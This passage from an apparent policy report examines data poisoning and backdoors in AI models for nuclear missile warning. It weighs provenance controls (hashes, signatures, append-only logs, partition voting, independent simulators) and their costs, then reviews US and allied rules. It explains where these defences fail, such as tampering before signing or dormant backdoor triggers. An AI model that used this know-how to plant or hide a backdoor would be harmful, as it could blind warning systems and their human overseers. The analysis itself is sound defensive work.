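- mistakes have small consequences;
- companies already use something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- engineers can check the output against a clear record of the truth;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
- some independent safeguard can limit the harm if it fails.

A model that decides whether a mass attack is under way does badly on the first four conditions. A model that only picks out single launches does better, because engineers can check it against thousands of recordings. Either model could meet the last two if conventional software ran alongside it and radar remained a separate check.

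States might also stay with hand-written rules, which have no training data to poison, although someone could still alter the code or thresholds. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green expected nuclear AI to be rule-based because the consequences of failure would be so severe. Hruby and Miller report this forecast without adopting it, and consider both rules and machine learning. The Air Force's 2024 contract for machine learning in missile warning suggests that the United States, at least, may not rely on rules alone.

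Messmer argues, however, that AI could analyse warning data faster and more thoroughly than people, which would give leaders more time. Hruby and Miller add that hypersonic missiles can manoeuvre in flight and that radars detect them later than ordinary ballistic missiles. Tracking them may require so many new sensors that people couldn't process all the data in time. Not using AI could therefore also lead to missed or late warnings, and Petrov's false alarm shows that older automation makes mistakes too.

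Hruby and Miller think AI would probably make nuclear war less likely if states used it with today's satellites and radars and managed the risks. But they say AI might also let officials send a warning before radar confirms an attack. Leaders would gain several minutes, during which they would depend on a single kind of sensor.

### Is poisoning a minor risk beside ordinary error?

The historical record is the best reason to think that ordinary errors are more likely than sabotage to cause a false alarm. Honest mistakes and faulty equipment caused the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and nobody has publicly documented a poisoned warning model. Unlike ordinary errors, sabotage also requires someone with access, a good prediction of what the model would learn and a reason to risk being caught.

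Another argument is that AI will have little influence on nuclear decisions. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that leaders will not hand their most important decision to a machine. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to suppliers, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It argues that arms races, human miscalculation and shorter decision times are more dangerous.

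This argument is persuasive about launch orders but less so about warning. A leader who would never let a machine decide might still act on false information that a machine helped produce. Miscalculation and short decision times would also make a corrupted model more dangerous, because people would have less chance to check it. AI Frontiers concedes that protecting AI from manipulated inputs is very difficult.

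Poisoning would be a smaller risk than ordinary error if a backdoor were unlikely enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model normally misses 1 per cent of attacks, and that there is a one in 1,000 chance it contains a backdoor that would make it miss 98 per cent of them. The possibility of a backdoor adds about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a miss, a tenth as much as ordinary error.

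With two models, a backdoor can cause more missed attacks than ordinary error does. If the models' ordinary errors are independent, both miss only 0.01 per cent of attacks. If they learned from the same poisoned data and the backdoor makes them fail together, it still adds about 0.1 percentage points, ten times as much. An accidental flaw in the shared data could do the same, and is probably more likely than a planted one. The owners would therefore have good reason to keep the two models' training data separate even if they thought sabotage very unlikely.

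## Which data-provenance controls have been proposed, and what would each catch?

Engineers can keep two models' training data separate only if they know where each record came from. Otherwise the same simulator or contractor could supply both sets without anyone noticing. Provenance is the record of where data came from, and lineage is the record of every change made since. Security agencies recommend protecting both with cryptography, which would reveal an intruder's edits to a file but would do much less to catch a file that was wrong from the start.

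### One record, from scenario to model

Most of the tools described here appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, Britain and New Zealand.

The simplest tool is a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one pixel of a satellite image changes about half of those bits. Engineers can store the hash and recalculate it later, and a mismatch means the file has changed. But an intruder who can edit the file may be able to replace the stored hash too.

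A digital signature can reveal whether a file has changed since it was signed. Software calculates the signature from the file's hash and a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone can then use the signer's public key to check that the signature fits both the file and the signer. An intruder without the private key can edit the file but can't produce a valid signature for the new version. The NSA and its partners recommend signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, which makes sense for recordings that engineers may reuse for decades.

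An append-only log lists every addition and change, and nobody can rewrite an old entry without leaving evidence. Each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

*h*ₖ = hash(entry *k*, *h*ₖ₋₁)

If someone rewrites entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. Whoever runs the log could recalculate them all, so another organisation should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

Suppose one simulated attack becomes record 4,217 in a training set. No state has published its procedure for a warning model, but a careful team might sign the record's history as follows.

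| Stage | Who signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst writes the scenario | The analyst | The scenario file |
| Programmers release a version of the simulator | The release manager | The program and its standard settings |
| The simulator produces the recording | The computer that runs it | The recording, the settings, the random numbers, and the hashes of the scenario and simulator |
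| A reviewer confirms the label | The reviewer | The label and the recording's hash |
| An engineer crops the recording | The engineer | The new version, a note of the change and the original's hash |
| A data manager assembles the training set | The data manager | A list of every record's hash |
| Engineers train the model | The training computer | The model, and the hashes of the list, the code and any model they started from |

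Cropping a recording creates a new entry and leaves the original in the database. Before training, software checks the signatures. The NSA advises engineers to stop the training run and audit the whole database if the check fails. The warning centre would check the finished model's signature in the same way before installing it.

Each signature includes the hash of what came before it, so together the signatures show the record's lineage. An investigator could trace a suspicious model back to the scenarios it was trained on, or find every model trained on a false scenario.

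Two other documents describe the data as a whole. A data card, which the NSA's guidance calls a data statement, explains how people collected a data set, what it contains and what it's unsuitable for. A bill of materials usually lists the components of a program. A version for data and models would also list the data sets, simulators and earlier models used to build a new model.

### Five kinds of corruption

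The table shows which tools would detect five problems before training. In the stolen-key case, an intruder signs an altered file with someone else's key.

| Tool | File altered after creation | Tampered simulator | Dishonest labeller | Stolen signing key | Honest but unrepresentative data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes stored elsewhere | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Digital signatures | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
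| Append-only log with lineage | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Data card | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Bill of materials | No | No | No | No | No |

The cryptographic tools are very good at detecting changes made to a file after it is signed. If an intruder dims the missile plume in record 4,217, its hash and signature will no longer match, even if the change is too small for a person to see. The check works equally well for one altered record or 10,000. It can't detect changes made before signing, so a contractor with intruders already on its network could sign the altered files as its own. The first signature should therefore come as early as possible, ideally from the satellite's ground station or the computer that runs the simulator.

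Signatures detect a tampered simulator only if the tampering happened after release. If a programmer enters a false brightness before release, the program and all its recordings will still have valid signatures. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the malicious code was covered by a valid signature because the hackers inserted it before the company signed its software. Checking the signature of the file on disk would also have missed the fast16 sabotage software, which altered simulators only as they loaded. A log could record when someone changed a setting, but a reviewer would still have to recognise the change as wrong.

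A dishonest labeller can sign false labels with a genuine key, but the signature still proves who supplied each label. If a supervisor finds one deliberate error, the team can remove everything that person labelled. Knowing this could happen might also deter some people.

Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese technology companies. An engineer who checked only the signature would likewise accept an altered recording signed with a stolen key. Comparing the recording's hash with the original's, stored elsewhere, would reveal the change. A log of signatures might too, if the key's owner noticed an entry they had not made. Once the owner discovers the theft, the team can cancel the key, but it must then work out which earlier signatures were genuine. Keeping the key in a device that does not export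 it makes copying harder, though an intruder who controls the attached computer could still use the device to sign files.

None of these cryptographic controls would have helped with the 1997 missile-defence test, in which the contractor TRW analysed about a third of the sensor's signals, because those signals could all have had valid signatures. A data card would have helped if its author had known what was missing and been willing to disclose it.

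The bill of materials has a "no" in every column because it doesn't detect corruption. Once someone had detected corruption by other means, the owners of several models could use the bill to quickly identify which models had used the same simulator.

### Controls that don't depend on records

A second simulator, built by people who have not seen the first one's code, could expose an error that both the log and the signatures treat as legitimate. Engineers would run the same scenarios through both and compare the results. Suppose the two programs' plume brightnesses normally differ by about 5 per cent in either direction, at random. Over 1,000 scenarios, random differences would mostly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty in the average of:

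5% / √1000 ≈ 0.16%

A consistent difference of 1 per cent would therefore be obvious. It would be harder to explain, because two honest teams would choose different approximations, some of which would also cause consistent differences. The comparison would not show which simulator was wrong, though a third simulator or a real recording might.

Requiring two people to approve each change would protect against a lone insider or a single stolen key. US forces already forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and a database could likewise reject any change that lacked two signatures. The rule adds no protection if the reviewer approves everything. Otherwise, how well it works depends on how many changes a saboteur needs. Suppose a reviewer has a one in five chance of recognising each bad change, independently. A labeller who submits 40 false labels is almost certain to be caught at least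 once. Someone who alters a simulator may need only one change, and has an 80 per cent chance of getting it approved. Simulator code therefore deserves much closer review than individual labels.

An independent agency could store recordings of real launches that the model's developers never see, and use these held-back launches to test the finished model. This would catch some errors, whatever their cause. With the miss rates from the earlier brightness example, a tampered simulator would raise the expected number of misses in 300 held-back launches from about 7 to about 48, too large an increase to attribute to chance.

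The developers would gradually learn from the test results, so the agency would need fresh recordings. Space launches would supply plenty, but tests on those recordings would not show how a model performs in a mass attack, or catch a backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary launches.

### Fifty models and a vote

Training models on separate parts of the data and having them vote limits the effect of any poisoned records that get into the training data. With 50 partitions and one model for each, adding one poisoned record can change at most one vote, as long as each record goes into only one partition and the models share nothing.

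Suppose 40 models vote "attack" and 10 vote "no attack". Each poisoned record can change at most one vote, which narrows the gap of 30 by two. After 14 poisoned records, the worst possible result is 26 to 24, and the answer is still "attack". After 15, it is a tie. The vote can therefore withstand 14 poisoned records, or 15 if the engineers have decided in advance that a tie means "attack". This holds whatever the records contain, even if nobody finds them.

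The limit is lower if an intruder alters existing records and the software uses each record's contents to choose its partition. An altered record could then move from one partition to another and might change two votes, so the vote could withstand only seven altered records. Assigning records to partitions by a permanent number would avoid this.

The guarantee also covers only a small number of corrupted records. If someone corrupted 100 records and the software distributed them at random, about 43 of the 50 partitions would receive at least one, and a vote of 40 to 10 would guarantee nothing. The poisoning might still fail, because each partition would contain only about two poisoned records, which may be too few to plant a backdoor. But splitting 5,000 simulated attacks among 50 partitions would also leave each model just 100 to learn from.

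A flaw in a shared simulator is worse because it affects every partition. All 50 models could learn the same mistake and vote for the same wrong answer. People might find a unanimous vote especially convincing.

Engineers could reduce this danger by dividing the data by source. Suppose five independently built simulators each supply ten partitions, and someone tampers with one simulator. This can change at most ten votes, so a result of 40 to 10 becomes 30 to 20 at worst, and the majority answer stays the same. Tampering with two simulators could change the answer. Similarly, if all of one labeller's work goes into a single partition, that person can change at most one vote, however many false labels they supply. However, each model would see a narrower range of data and would probably make more mistakes.

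The NSA and its partners also suggest combining several distinct models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. They don't specify how to divide the data among the models, although the protection depends mostly on that.

### What the controls would cost

Hashing and signing take little computing time or storage. A million recordings of 10 megabytes each would take up 10 terabytes, which one ordinary computer processing 500 megabytes a second could hash in under six hours. Quantum-resistant signatures take up a few kilobytes each, or a few gigabytes for the whole set.

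Staff would be a larger expense, because someone has to issue keys, replace lost ones and connect old equipment that wasn't designed to sign data. Converting a file to a new format changes its hash, so a harmless conversion can make the file fail its check. If one file in 10,000 failed for a harmless reason like this, a set of a million would produce 100 false alarms, and staff would have to investigate each one or get used to ignoring them.

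A second reviewer would double the reviewing time, which is practical for the 5,000 simulated attacks but not for the full million records. Training 50 models, each on a fiftieth of the data, need not take much more computing than training one model on everything. But running all 50 on every detection would take about 50 times as much computing as running one, and the warning centre would have to finish within seconds.

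Independent simulators would probably cost the most. There is no public cost figure for a missile-warning simulator, but each one would need its own programmers, measurements and accreditation. The Pentagon's test office already reports gaps in the accredited models of missile defence, so the Pentagon seems unlikely to pay for several complete simulators. It would be more realistic to build a second version of only the most important parts, such as the models of the exhaust plumes from a rival's main missiles.

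Some large collections of web images are distributed as lists of web addresses, some of which have expired. Anyone who buys an expired address can replace the image there. The NSA and its partners report that people could poison some of these collections for about $1,000, and in at least one case for $60. If the list included a hash of each original image, people downloading the collection could detect a replacement. This threat matters for missile warning mainly if engineers start from a model that somebody else trained on web images.

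Evidence that the controls work in practice comes mostly from ordinary software, where signatures on updates are routine. No public evidence shows that any missile-warning programme signs its training data, withholds launch data from its contractors or uses partition voting.

### Who has to use them?

The NSA's guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that defence companies and owners of national security systems are "encouraged" to review the guidance. US law counts systems that command military forces as national security systems, so the advice extends to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

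Some of the advice from the NSA and its partners suits a warning model poorly. They suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison, but later experiments on language models found that this gave little protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. They recommend removing statistically unusual records, which could delete valid examples of rare attacks. They also say that gradual changes in a model's performance probably mean that the world has changed, while abrupt ones are more likely to mean an attack, but a dormant backdoor would cause no change until its trigger appeared.

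The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies to every AI system that the department or its contractors operate for military use, though not retroactively to those already in service. It calls for records of where data came from and how reliable they are, integrity checks on data and models, and a software bill of materials. It also lists isolating the training computers from other networks as an option. But the guide consists mainly of best practices, from which each organisation chooses those it considers suitable and feasible.

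The most important binding rule is the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It covers national security systems and secret "special access" programmes, so it includes NC3 software. It requires Pentagon organisations to keep a bill of materials for their software and a verifiable build history, with cryptographic evidence that nobody has tampered with it. These requirements would help protect a simulator as well as a finished model.

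The instruction also sets a higher standard for integrity than the 2020 rules for contractors' classified computers, which default to "low". The Department of War now requires at least "moderate" integrity for the facilities that develop its software, and for unclassified source code and related technical files with a military use. The instruction's examples of such files include build scripts and test data, but not training data.

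There are three gaps that matter for a warning model:

- The instruction excludes software that the Pentagon funds as research or as a prototype, until that software enters acquisition or operational use. A simulator could stay in a laboratory while the model it trained went into service.
- Teams must keep a record of "significant datasets used to generate or test software". This comes from a section about using AI to write programs, so it is unclear whether it covers the recordings that train a missile classifier.
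- Organisations can apply for exceptions.

Hershkovitz recommends that agencies require provenance and integrity controls when people create data sets and models, not only when they deploy them. A record can't show what happened before it began, so the exclusion of research software is probably the most serious of these gaps.

### What Congress ordered

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, could close some of these gaps. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI contractors and write it into their contracts. The framework must cover data poisoning and insider threats. The section also applies to the data used to develop a system, while the Pentagon's own instruction is unclear about whether it covers that data.

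The law requires an update to Congress by mid-June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework. The Pentagon must weigh the benefits of any new requirement against how much it would slow AI down. It must also give priority to the "most highly capable" AI systems that may interest attackers. A missile classifier might not qualify, because it could be a small, simple model, even though few systems would interest an enemy more. Congress also wanted the framework to build on existing programmes such as CMMC, but the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC's outside assessments in July.

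A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for all its AI and required a report on its current practices by 31 August 2026. The Congressional Research Service's summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, lists data poisoning among the risks the policy must address, but the enacted text doesn't use the term. It names model tampering and supply-chain attacks, which the Pentagon could interpret to include poisoning. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (U.S. Congress, 2025) also required the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other states.

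It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the policy or the framework. Lawfare describes AI cybersecurity as one area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, which makes compliance more likely. But the Pentagon's leaders also want AI adopted quickly. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes their January 2026 memoranda as an agenda for "wartime-speed" work on AI and data. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense* reports that the administration has refused to follow some of Congress's other instructions in the same act.

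None of these rules is specific to nuclear warning. In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States had no agreed guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belonged in NC3. The general rules have become stricter since then, but they don't cover that decision.

### Allies and a pending bill

Other governments' rules are also general. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI include traceability but set no technical standard for training data. The British defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI in 2024. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk civilian systems to document where their data came from, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

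Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the US Senate in June 2026. The bill counts the poisoning of training data as a security incident, and its definition of "high-consequence" AI includes uses related to NC3. Before a high-consequence system entered service, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests, under hostile conditions where feasible, and that it kept records good enough for an investigation. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress at least 15 days in advance.

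These requirements might still not apply to an early-warning model. The bill lists systems that the Pentagon must treat as high-consequence, including AI that selects nuclear targets or carries out a launch, but the list doesn't include AI that detects an attack. The defence secretary could add warning models under a general category for systems whose failure could cause deaths or strategic surprise.

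The bill has gone to the Armed Services Committee and is not law. The next defence authorisation act would be the obvious way to pass it, but that has stalled too. The House passed its version in July, while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's over the war with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress still had to negotiate a final text, with little time left before control of both chambers changed.
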